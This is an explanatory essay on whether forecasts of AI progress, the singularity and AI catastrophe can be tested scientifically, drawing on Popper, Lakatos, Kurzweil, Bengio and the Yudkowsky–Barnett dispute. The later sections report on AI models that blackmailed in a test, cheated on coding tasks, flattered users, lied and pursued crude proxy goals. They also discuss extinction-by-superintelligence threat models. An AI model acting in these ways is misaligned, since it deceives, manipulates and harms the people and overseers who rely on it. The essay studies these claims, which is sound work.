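It is still true, more narrowly, that prominent people who publicly predict when AI will change an industry tend to be too early, as Simon, Hinton and Musk were. Contrasting them with today's survey respondents would misleadingly suggest that AI forecasters have become cautious, because Michie's 1972 survey was also much more cautious than the famous forecasts of its time. Part of the difference between then and now is that researchers have started scoring the quieter majority's forecasts.

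It therefore makes sense to add time to a company's launch date, especially if the product has to work in the physical world. Recent evidence does not support making the same adjustment to the median of a survey or tournament, and doing so would have made forecasts about language and mathematics worse.

Assuming that AI will always beat the forecasts isn't justified either. Most of the recent surprises came from a single burst of progress in language models, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent surprises would be. The 2016 panel's forecasts were too early about as often as they were too late, and the Metaculus forecasts showed no overall bias. Good short-range forecasters may also be no better than others at the long-range questions that people care about most. In the Persuasion Tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions was almost uncorrelated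 with their views about the risks of the coming century.

The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

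## Whether the course of technology can be predicted scientifically

A forecaster can have a good record without a scientific theory of what they forecast. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody could have such a theory about the course of history. Critics have used his argument against predictions of a singularity, a supposed point at which machine intelligence makes technical change too fast or too deep to foresee.

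Popper argued against historicism, his name for the view that social scientists should predict the course of history and can do so by finding the laws or patterns behind it. His main target was Marxism. He did so in a 1948 lecture, "Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences", and in the 1957 book *The Poverty of Historicism*.

### Laws, trends and prophecies

Popper pointed out that most scientific predictions are conditional. A physicist can say that a boiler will explode under certain conditions, and an economist can say that a black market will develop if goods are scarce, the government controls prices and nobody effectively punishes illegal sellers. Neither is saying that the explosion or the black market will actually happen.

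To predict an event, a scientist has to combine a law with facts about the particular case. Popper gives the example of a thread in a passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*. Suppose the law is that every thread of a certain kind breaks under any weight above one pound, and the fact is that somebody has hung two pounds on one of them. Together they imply that the thread will break.

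Astronomers predict eclipses in the same way, and their success made long-range predictions about society look respectable. Popper replied that the method works over long periods only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes him. The planets repeat their movements with little outside interference, but a modern society keeps changing, often because of new discoveries.

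Popper also thought that historicists confused laws with trends. A law holds wherever its conditions are met, whereas a trend occurs in one place over one period and continues only as long as the conditions behind it do. Marx, for example, described a trend for factories and machines to accumulate, but Popper doubted that it would continue in a rapidly shrinking population. The trends he had in mind included technical progress, and he accused historicists of a "poverty of imagination" because they couldn't imagine their favourite trend ending.

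Popper called an unconditional forecast of history a prophecy if no tested law supported it. A prophecy can come true by accident, so coming true doesn't make it scientific. By this standard, Simon's forecast about the world chess champion would still have been a prophecy even if a computer had won the title in 1967.

### The argument from the growth of knowledge

The distinction between laws and trends leaves open the possibility that somebody will discover real laws of history. Popper (1957), in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, claimed to rule this out for strictly logical reasons. The argument has five steps:

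1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical science of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore the historicists' main aim is mistaken, and historicism collapses.

The first step of Popper's argument is hard to deny, especially for a technology like AI. But the argument works only if knowledge continues to influence history, and our main evidence that it will is that it has so far. Popper is therefore relying on a trend himself, though a fairly safe one.

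The argument depends mainly on its second step. Popper's informal reason for it is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If a physicist in 1890 had been able to predict the theory of relativity in detail, physicists would have had the theory in 1890. Popper also gave a formal proof that no predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can work out its own future results in advance, because by the time it finishes, the results are no longer in the future. He extended the proof to groups of predictors, and so to whole societies.

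### Certainty, dates and probabilities

The argument rules out knowing the content of a discovery before anyone makes it, but not knowing that there will be a discovery. On the day before an election, nobody knows who will win, but everyone can predict that people will know within a few days. Similarly, someone in 2025 could have predicted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 without knowing how the proof would go.

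Most AI forecasts predict what a machine will achieve without specifying how it will work. Turing forecast how often interrogators would correctly tell the machine from the human, but he didn't claim to know what program they would face. The formal proof also leaves some predictions possible. A chess program can't predict its own move before it has finished choosing it, but anyone can predict that the move will be legal.

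Popper could answer that predicting a date is different. To say when a discovery will come, one has to know how much work remains, and this depends on ideas that nobody has had yet. This serious difficulty helps explain why AI researchers predicted that a Millennium Prize problem would be solved decades later than it was. It is a reason to be very uncertain about the date, but it doesn't prove that every estimate is worthless. Someone can give a 30% chance of a proof by 2040 without claiming to know the missing ideas. They can base the figure on how often mathematicians have solved similar problems, and others can score it along with the rest of their forecasts.

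In the 2016 survey, machine learning researchers judged the overall pace of progress about right but were poor at predicting which milestones would come first. This is roughly consistent with the idea that people can sometimes estimate the pace of discovery without knowing what the discoveries will be.

Popper's claim that no *rational* method can predict the growth of knowledge is therefore stronger than his argument supports. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hudelson argued in 1980 that Popper had failed to show that there are no laws of social development, or that we could not know them. In *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, Sandberg (2021) considered where Popper's critique "overshoots its goal" and how to study the long-run future in a falsifiable way.

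Popper also wrote that the argument refutes historical predictions only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may affect the events predicted, and that it is compatible with testing economic theories by their conditional predictions. These limits don't help AI forecasters much, because AI depends on new knowledge more than most things do. Forecasters can still offer dates and probabilities, but they can't claim to derive them from a law of history.

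### Technological prediction

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper contrasted a warning that a typhoon is coming with a statement about how to build a shelter that will survive one. The warning concerns an event nobody can prevent. Popper called the statement about the shelter a technological prediction, because it tells people what to do if they want a certain result.

An engineer's estimate that a bridge will take three years to build is mostly a technological prediction. The engineer assumes that the money will arrive and the ground is as solid as the surveyors reported, and relies on physical laws and experience with many other bridges.

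AI developers can predict some results of their work scientifically. Before OpenAI finished training its language model GPT-4, it forecast how well the model would predict text, using results from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The forecast was accurate, but OpenAI could not tell from it what a model that predicted text that well would be able to do, or when AI would reach human level.

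Armstrong and colleagues' distinction between grind and insight is useful here, because an estimate of grind is a technological prediction, while an estimate of when an insight will come is closer to a prophecy. Moravec's 1998 forecast contained both. It extended a measured trend to estimate how much computing power $1,000 would buy. Its claim that human-like machines would follow soon afterwards assumed that programmers would have the necessary ideas in time.

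*Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* similarly places speculation about the singularity between technological prediction and prophecy. People would build the singularity, but it would also mark a permanent limit on what they could understand. Detailed descriptions of life afterwards are harder to defend than estimates of when it might begin, because the concept implies that people can't foresee what follows.

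### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The American historian Henry Adams proposed a law of accelerating progress before Kurzweil did. Fisher and Severini report that Adams put forward his "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, basing it on the growth of coal output. He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

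By Adams's figures, coal output doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. At that rate, it would have grown about 4,000-fold between 1900 and 2020, but it grew only about tenfold. Oil and gas partly replaced coal, but the combined energy from all three still rose only about twentyfold.

Kurzweil's version allows for individual technologies levelling off. Each follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then very fast, then slowing down. A new technology with a steeper curve then takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. This "cascade of S-curves" is supposed to add up to exponential growth.

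He applied the law to far more than computers. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he traced the growth of order from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang through living things and brains to human technology. He predicted that human and machine intelligence would merge in the next stage, the singularity, in the mid-2040s, and that intelligence would eventually spread from Earth and "saturate" the universe.

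In Popper's terms, this is a trend, not a law. A law must apply to new cases so that people can test it, but the universe has only one history. Popper made the same point about life on Earth, comparing it to a caterpillar. However carefully people watch one caterpillar, they can't learn from it that it will turn into a butterfly.

One could defend Kurzweil's law by applying it to each technology separately. The claim would then be that whenever a useful technology reaches its limits, a faster-growing one replaces it. This can be tested, but it is false as a general rule. Airliners became much faster until about 1960 but, apart from Concorde, have not become faster since. If Kurzweil restricts the claim to computing, it fits the facts much better, but he needs to explain what is special about computing and how long that will last.

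A good forecasting record wouldn't make the trend a law either. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, quotes the Marxist philosopher Adam Schaff, who argued that people had used the laws of social development to make predictions and had thereby shown that these laws can be known. But predictions can be correct for many reasons, including short-term trends and luck. In any case, independent graders judged fewer than half of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 correct.

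### The charge of historicism

Fisher and Severini report that in 2020 the systems theorist Graeme Snooks accused Kurzweil and others of unscientific historicism, arguing that their models could not support their conclusions. Snooks proposed a more dynamic model of human and cosmic development instead. If Popper is right, this does not solve the problem, because that development is a unique process and even a better model of it can't be tested on another one.

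Perone, in *The same old historicism, now on AI*, objects only to futurists presenting their predictions as scientific, and he considers some of the predictions valuable. He quotes Popper's remark that it is flattering to "belong to the inner circle of the initiated" who can predict history. This flattery may explain why prophecy appeals to people, but it isn't evidence that any particular prophecy is wrong.

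A reader who had worked at the research firm Gartner agreed with Perone that futurology is not a science, but reported that audits had found his team's information security forecasts correct about 82% of the time. The figure is self-reported, and such forecasts usually look only a few years ahead. Still, it illustrates that a forecast can be useful without being scientific in Popper's sense.

The charge of historicism fits some forecasters better than others. It fits Vinge, who in a 1983 article called the singularity inevitable and wrote that the process leading to it was "not important". It also fits Kurzweil, who called the singularity our "destiny".

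Popper's criticism fits other writers less well. In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave two conditions for a technological transformation of humanity: that current trends continue, and that superintelligence is technically possible. He thought both were likely but did not guarantee either. I. J. Good's forecast of an intelligence explosion is also conditional. Popper would not have called these scientific predictions, because neither man had a tested law connecting the conditions to the outcome, but neither claimed that the outcome was inevitable.

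### Whether belief in the singularity is faith

In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2012), Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello argued that people who believe in the singularity are fideists, meaning that they believe on faith, without relying on reason or evidence. They compared the singularity to the miracles of Christianity, which are also momentous, distant in time and unseen by believers. They based their conclusion on finding no sound argument for the singularity, either from first principles or from observation, but they did not conclude that it would never happen.

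Some critics rely more on the religious tone of the singularity idea. They can point to Kurzweil, who was asked in a documentary whether God exists and replied, "Not yet." *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a fierce attack on AI speculation, describes the singularity as a fusion of religion and technophilia. The resemblance is real, but it's weak evidence about the future, because a forecast can appeal to people for religious reasons and still have good evidence behind it.

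Bringsjord and colleagues' own argument is better because it focuses on the evidence. It seems right against somebody who is certain of the singularity, but it is less persuasive against somebody who gives the singularity a modest probability, because that requires much less evidence. Grba makes a related objection to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, arguing that it describes what a superintelligent program might do without explaining how such a program would come to exist. By 2026 machines had proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. This gives some support to the idea that machines can surpass people at research, but it doesn't show that they would then improve themselves explosively.

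### Modis and the S-curve

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis disagrees with Kurzweil about the shape of the curve. His early work on complexity supplied much of the data in *The Singularity Is Near*, but he thinks Kurzweil fitted the wrong function. Anything that grows under competition eventually meets limits, Modis argues, so an apparently exponential trend is usually the first half of an S-curve. The standard S-curve, called a logistic curve, follows the equation

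$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r\,x\left(1 - \frac{x}{K}\right),$$

where $x$ is the level of the technology, $r$ its initial growth rate and $K$ the ceiling. Without the term in brackets, growth would be exponential. When a technology has reached 1% of its ceiling, that term slows its growth rate by only 1%, and at a tenth of the ceiling by 10%. Real measurements vary enough to hide such small differences. The curves separate clearly only later, and at half the ceiling the growth rate has halved.

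Kurzweil replies that he and Modis disagree only about how long growth will take to level off. This is a larger concession than it may seem, because his dates depend on growth continuing until the 2040s, and no one can determine from the early data on a logistic curve whether it will.

Modis has to estimate the upper limit of growth to predict when it will level off. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the spread of internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population, though he warned that the forecast was not strictly scientific. Fisher and Severini put the US figure at around 92% and still rising. Internet use was an easy case, because a percentage can't exceed 100. Technology as a whole has no known maximum, so a forecast of when it will level off is as speculative as a forecast that it won't.

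### Trends that lasted for decades

Moore's law is the best example of predictable technological progress. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he forecast a doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971. Doubling every two years would give about 55 billion by 2020, and a large Nvidia chip from that year had 54 billion.

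The match looks a little less impressive after adjusting for chip size. The Nvidia chip is about seventy times as large as the Intel one, so transistor density doubled only about every 2.7 years. Even so, someone who relied on the trend in 1975 would have predicted the computers of later decades much better than someone who ignored it because it wasn't a law.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Popper as holding that no prediction can be based on a trend, although he accepted that observing trends could be useful in practice. The claim is correct if "prediction" means a deduction from laws, but it would have been bad advice for forecasters. Russell and Norvig's correct forecast about computer chess, for example, relied on a trend.

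Popper was nevertheless right that trends depend on conditions, and some of those behind Moore's law are now known. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of chips required more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The trend therefore lasted only because companies kept hiring more researchers. Chip makers also planned their investments around the expected doubling, which helped make the forecast come true. Popper called a prediction's influence on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect".

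A sensible forecaster would therefore state Moore's law conditionally, as what will happen if spending keeps growing and engineers don't reach a physical limit. This makes it more like a technological prediction, though people still have to judge whether the conditions will hold. Long experience with computing justifies much more confidence about the next few years than about the 2040s, and almost none about the destiny of the universe.

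### Stating the singularity as a hypothesis

A different reply to the critics is that they are attacking a muddle, and that there are clearer versions of the idea. The computer scientist Amnon Eden and colleagues invited supporters and opponents to write for a 2012 collection, *Singularity Hypotheses*, and printed a short rebuttal from a known critic after each essay. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, summarises what he learned from the project. He argues that every careful account has three elements:

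- **Acceleration:** some quantity, such as computing power per dollar or economic output, grows at an increasing pace.
- **Discontinuity:** there is a turning point in history beyond which people can't foresee events.
- **Superintelligence:** minds appear that are so far beyond ours that IQ scores become meaningless.

Eden also separates two scenarios that people often confuse. In one, machines become superintelligent by themselves. In the other, which Kurzweil prefers, people become superintelligent by merging with their technology. Evidence for the first would not necessarily support the second. Language models, for example, have improved enormously without being connected to human brains.

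The list of elements is useful because someone can accept some and reject others. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity. He measures the energy that flows through each gram of a system per second and finds a long rise from galaxies to living things to machines. He argues that superintelligence would be no more important on that scale than earlier steps.

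But the elements are still loosely defined. Eden's examples of acceleration include computing power, economic growth, energy flows and lists of evolutionary milestones, so a supporter can pick whichever has accelerated most. Economic output did not accelerate noticeably as AI improved in the early 2020s, while computing power per dollar grew quickly. A hypothesis that named one quantity in advance would be easier to prove wrong. Eden has clarified what the disagreement is about, but he hasn't shown that a singularity is likely.

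He is also too confident in writing that experts largely agree on when human-level AI will arrive. The surveys show that they largely disagree.

### Whether the disagreement is really about history

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, argue that people disagree about whether AI will transform society mainly because they view history differently, not because they disagree about the technology. They call those who expect a transformation "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". Within each camp, they distinguish people who make strong claims from those who are more cautious about what anyone can know.

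They think the camps disagree on three questions: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead one can reasonably predict, and whether technological progress will speed up, stay steady or stall. In their view, the answer to the third depends on whether innovations arise faster than bottlenecks, the obstacles that hold up progress elsewhere. Progress builds on itself if they do and stagnates if bottlenecks multiply faster. They think none of the three questions can be settled by scientific proof.

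The dispute between Kurzweil and Modis supports them well, because the two men drew opposite conclusions from much the same data. The economist Daron Acemoglu's decision to estimate AI's effects no more than ten years ahead also supports them, since a benchmark can't settle a disagreement between a sceptic who won't discuss 2045 and a futurist who focuses on it. In the Persuasion Tournament, short-term accuracy was not linked to long-term views, which provides some indirect support.

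Fisher and Severini suspect surveys only hide these assumptions. Bostrom dismissed Kurzweil's arguments in 2014 and relied on expert polls instead, but about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run. This is a fair objection to those polls, but it applies much less to the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers.

On the first question, they ask transformationalists to prove too much. A machine that does scientists' work would transform science even if John Searle and other philosophers are right to doubt that a machine could really be intelligent. A transformation also doesn't require exponential growth, because steady progress can eventually bring machines to human level too. The shape of the growth curve affects when machines reach that level and how fast things change afterwards.

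Evidence can also help answer the third question. Bloom and colleagues estimated that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years, which measures how quickly bottlenecks are growing. If AI reversed that decline across many fields, sceptics would have a reason to change their minds, and if it didn't, transformationalists would. Acemoglu has argued that where it's hard to say what a good result is, AI will learn mostly by copying people and won't surpass them. Results in management or design could refute him, but the mathematical proofs of 2026 don't, because a computer can check a proof.

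New systems have changed people's forecasts, as the surveys of researchers before and after ChatGPT's release showed. It is unlikely that so many researchers changed their view of history in a year. Views of history probably matter most for forecasts about the distant future and for people who are certain of the outcome, while technical results change everyone else's forecasts.

Fisher and Severini interpreted the writings of selected authors and did not survey forecasters, so their evidence can't show how much forecasts depend on beliefs about how technology developed in the past and how much on knowledge of current systems. A direct test would ask forecasters about both, then check which set of answers better predicts the dates they give.

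## Whether forecasts of superintelligence can be tested

Popper's best-known test is that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be false. Critics often object that forecasts of superintelligence or AI catastrophe fail this test. Some do, but whether a forecast fails depends more on its wording than on how strange the predicted future is.

### Dates, "some day" and "never"

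| Claim | What would refute it | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines will match people by 1985 | Reaching 1986 without such a machine | Such a machine by 1985 |
| Machines will match people some day | No observation | One such machine |
| Machines will never match people | One such machine | No observation |
| There is a 70% chance that machines will match people by 1985 | No single outcome, only a poor record over many forecasts | No single outcome, only a good record over many forecasts |
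| If machines match people, they will soon surpass them | A machine that matches people, but no machine that soon surpasses them | A machine that matches people, soon followed by one that surpasses them |

"Some day" claims have the same form as "unicorns exist". Finding a unicorn would confirm that statement, but no search could refute it, because an undiscovered one might always exist. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is one reason Popper rejected the view that a claim is scientific if people could in principle verify it.

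By Popper's criterion, the sceptic who says "never" makes a more scientific claim than the enthusiast who says "some day", because only the sceptic can be proved wrong. Bar-Hillel, for example, wrote in 1962 that machine translation would never approach the quality of qualified translators, and he turned out to be wrong.

This doesn't make "never" more likely to be true. Popper valued falsifiable claims for their risk of being wrong, and that risk grows as a claim rules out more possibilities. "Never" is riskier than "not by 2100" because it also rules out success in every year after 2100.

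A sceptic can also make a forecast of "never" unfalsifiable by refusing to count any machine as intelligent. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, objects to the claim that AIs cannot have "true intelligence" and says he thinks the discussion should be about what they can do. A forecast that machines will never be truly intelligent cannot be tested unless the forecaster describes something that only a truly intelligent machine could do.

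Forecasts of extinction from superintelligence are hard to test directly. The claim "If anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone will die" could be refuted by building one and surviving, but nobody who takes the claim seriously wants to run that test. If the claim is true, nobody will be left to record the result. Any useful test has to be done earlier, by checking what the theory behind the forecast implies about weaker machines.

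### The charge that catastrophe forecasts are unfalsifiable

In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published an essay on the website of his firm, a16z, in which he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "profound category error". He considered it unscientific and asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He said its supporters mainly answered that nobody could prove it wouldn't happen.

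These are good questions, but Andreessen doesn't answer them well for his own claims either. He wrote that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will". He expected new industries to hire people if machines took over all existing work, and the cycle to repeat if machines took those jobs too. He didn't say how much unemployment, or how many years of it, would show he was wrong.

He also argued that AI is no more likely to come alive than a toaster, but few careful writers worry that it will. Eden had already complained in 2016 that critics attack the plots of films. Nearly all the serious accounts Eden reviewed reject the idea of hostile machines and focus on machines that are indifferent to people, which don't need to be alive to be dangerous.

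*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a more careful case against the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that AIs trained with anything like current methods will develop preferences very different from ours, and that once these AIs are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

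Barnett and colleagues ask what the theory predicts about the AIs that companies have already trained with these methods, rather than demanding a hostile superintelligence as evidence. They call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts nothing about these AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence about an AI's motives, because companies train AIs to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to work is plotting to poison the office. They say this is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

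Their criticism is not entirely consistent. They write that the theory most naturally predicts that people would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely if ever happens. If so, the theory is falsifiable, and the evidence so far counts against it. They also have a commercial interest in the question, since they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite incidents involving existing systems that they think look just like what their theory predicts. These include a Claude model that resorted to blackmail in a test, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users excessively. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and flattery are human failings, so they fit a theory of human-like motives better than one of alien motives.

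Probability theory provides a way to hold both sides to their claims. For any theory $T$ and possible evidence $E$,

$$P(T) = P(T \mid E)\,P(E) + P(T \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E).$$

If seeing some evidence would raise a person's confidence in a claim, not seeing it must lower that confidence, because their present confidence is an average of what it would be in each case. If Yudkowsky and Soares count these incidents in their favour, they have to accept that a long series of powerful models without such incidents would count against them. By the same rule, Barnett and colleagues can't count friendly behaviour as evidence for safety while dismissing every unfriendly incident.

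### Bengio's change of mind

In *Superintelligence* (2022), Bengio criticised headlines such as one announcing that AI could surpass the human brain by 2029. He wrote that such dates had no scientific basis, because research can stall for a long time or advance quickly after a breakthrough. He thought readers should be warier of more precise dates.

Bengio was nevertheless confident that people could build machines smarter than themselves. He reasoned that the brain is a machine, so its level of intelligence must be physically possible, and he saw no reason why engineers couldn't avoid some of its biases and give a machine more memory. His claim fails Popper's test because no observation could refute a forecast for "some day", but he had good arguments for it, and better grounds than the newspaper had for 2029.

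A year later, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), Bengio gave his own forecast. He had expected human-level AI to take "decades to centuries" but now expected it in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He had not foreseen how well ChatGPT would handle language. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, probably without any fundamental change in design, although Bengio had argued in his papers that reasoning would need new ingredients.

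His new forecast covers 2028 to 2043 and is much easier to score than his old one. In 2024 he also defined human-level AI as a machine at least as good as a human expert at basically any cognitive task, excluding physical work.

Bengio defended making such forecasts by distinguishing what scientists should assert from what decision-makers should prepare for. He cited a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard over a nuclear chain reaction, which Fermi gave a 10% chance. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would work and take precautions. This argument is a good reason to prepare for early dates, but it doesn't make Bengio's 90% any more scientific than the dates he criticised in 2022, because he still had no tested theory of how AI would progress.

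Bengio has also changed his mind about the danger. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he had become more optimistic about a technical fix, which would build safer systems on a model that has no goals and only makes honest predictions.

### Whether a track record can support a risk estimate

If a forecaster gives AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction, the number itself can't be refuted by what happens. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider three ways to justify such a number:

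- **Past cases:** An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there are no past events similar enough to extinction by AI.
- **A theory:** Astronomers can estimate how often a very large asteroid will hit the Earth by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government policy.
- **Judgement:** A forecaster can ask people to trust a personal estimate because of a good record on other questions.

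Forecasts based on judgement vary widely. In the Persuasion Tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a long record wouldn't show whom to trust about rare events. They imagine a forecaster, F, who knows the true probability of every event, and another, G, who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. G would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts from each to be 95% sure that F had the better Brier score, or a hundred million with a different scoring rule.

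The trillion is so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so one of them may get more predictable questions. If both answered the same questions, as they would in a tournament, most of this luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough. If every question were about an event with a true chance below 1%, about a thousand would do. That is a lot of work but feasible, so the calculation doesn't show that exaggerating small risks is undetectable in general.

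Their point about past cases is more serious. A thousand good forecasts about floods and coups might show little about how well someone can forecast superintelligence, just as a good record on elections wouldn't make someone's forecast of an alien landing credible.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on these probabilities. A reader, Aryeh Englander, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary or would increase the risk. He concluded only that governments should prefer policies that would be reasonable across a wide range of estimates, not that they should restrict AI.

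### Crude uses of Popper

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström gave the name "vulgopopperian" to someone who finds an asymmetry between two hypotheses and uses it to put the whole burden of proof on the one they dislike. His main example was a dispute with two colleagues in Gothenburg, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, about two hypotheses:

- **H1:** Superintelligence is too hard for human technology to achieve by 2100, except perhaps by extreme luck.
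- **H2:** Superintelligence is within reach by 2100 if technological progress continues unhampered.

According to Häggström, his colleagues treated H1 like "all swans are white". One superintelligent machine would refute it, but they thought people could assume H1 was true until somebody built one. They dismissed arguments for H2 as showing a "mere logical possibility".

Häggström replied that somebody who disliked H1 could make the reverse argument, insisting that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be some provable obstacle, and that people should accept H2 until somebody finds it. He considered both rules arbitrary and thought the evidence for each hypothesis should be weighed in the same way.

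He is right about the burden of proof. A falsifiable hypothesis is easier to test, but that isn't a reason to favor it before it has been tested. His argument isn't evidence that H2 is probable, though, and he didn't claim it was.

Dubhashi compared the worry about superintelligence to the fear that a particle collider at CERN would create a black hole and destroy the world. Häggström replied that physicists had published strong arguments that the collider was safe, whereas nobody had done the same for superintelligence. Besides asking for proof of the danger, a sceptic could offer arguments that superintelligence would be safe.

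### Theories that predict the same things

Barnett had complained before the book came out that MIRI's researchers rarely made novel predictions about what would happen before the catastrophe. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* project, replied that a theory is unfalsifiable only relative to another theory. If the theory that AI will kill everyone predicts the same events as the theory that it won't, until it is too late, evidence can't test either against the other. That is unfortunate, but it is no reason to prefer the reassuring theory. Barnett put the chance of extinction this century below 20% and thought several people at MIRI put it above 80%. On Kokotajlo's view, such a gap comes from what people believed before looking at the evidence.

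By Popper's definition, Kokotajlo is wrong that "superintelligence will never be built" and "superintelligence will be built some day" are symmetric, because a single superintelligent machine would refute the first and nothing could refute the second. He has a better case if the question is how confident to be in each claim, because each year without superintelligence is slight evidence for "never" and against "some day", though it refutes neither.

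Kokotajlo thought falsifiability was more useful for judging people. In his view, a good forecaster looks for questions on which their theory and its rivals disagree, then makes a specific prediction or offers a bet. He judged MIRI better at this than the average intellectual but worse than some others who worry about AI. Barnett said he wouldn't call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next few years. They agreed, in effect, that people can hold much the same view of the danger in a testable or an untestable form.

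In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) provide some evidence that the two sides share a view of the present. They used language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, and compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs, but the speakers disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes, and rarely about current facts. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agreed on the current state of the technology, but not on how fast it will advance or whether people could recover from a failure. However, one podcast's guests aren't a representative sample, and people may avoid disputing facts in a friendly interview.

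Yudkowsky also rejects the demand to rely only on what people have already observed. *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* tells a parable in which the spokesman for a Ponzi scheme urges people to ignore elaborate theories, because everyone who has invested so far has got back 144% of their money after two years. Those returns are poor evidence because a theory of how such schemes work also predicts good returns until the collapse. The parable shows that friendly AIs today don't prove that later ones will be safe. But investors have seen many Ponzi schemes collapse, and they can ask to inspect the accounts. There are no similar past cases for the theory that AI will turn on people, so it needs other support.

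Yudkowsky also replies that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. Anyone can predict that the best chess program will beat them, even if they can't predict its moves. This is true, but people are confident of the result because such programs have already won thousands of games. Even when the path is uncertain, a theory usually implies something about it. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where telescopes should see it next month.

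### Lakatos's test

The philosopher Imre Lakatos revised Popper's criterion to apply to a series of theories over time. Scientists working in what he called a research programme share a hard core of assumptions. *Kuhn vs Popper; the philosophy of Lakatos* (2011) explains that when a prediction fails, scientists usually keep the core and change a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses. Lakatos thought this was legitimate as long as the programme was progressive, meaning that it kept predicting new facts. A degenerating programme only explains facts after other people have found them.

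*Science and Pseudoscience* (Lakatos, 1973) gives Halley's comet as an example of successful prediction. Halley used Newton's theory to predict when the comet would return, and it did, after both men had died. Lakatos's example of failure was Marxism, whose supporters explained afterwards why revolutions had not happened where they expected.

The hard core of MIRI's programme is that training a very capable machine will give it goals its makers didn't intend, and that it will pursue them against people's interests. The programme has had some success in predicting new facts. In a review with the same title as the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that around 2008 he and most of his colleagues considered Yudkowsky's worries "comically premature". He now writes that AIs have shown some of the behaviour Yudkowsky warned about, including lying.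 Duncan Sabien, who defends the book, makes a similar claim about deception, hacking and AIs that pursue a crude substitute for the intended goal.

These predictions deserve some credit because most experts didn't share them. But they had no dates or expected frequencies, and some of the best-known cases, such as the blackmail, come from scenarios that researchers designed to provoke bad behaviour. Barnett and colleagues add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easy it would be to make such capable AIs behave in a friendly way. If Yudkowsky and Soares explain the friendliness only afterwards, as role-playing, Lakatos would call their research programme degenerating. They could avoid this by predicting what will end the role-playing, such as an AI gaining a power it never had in training.

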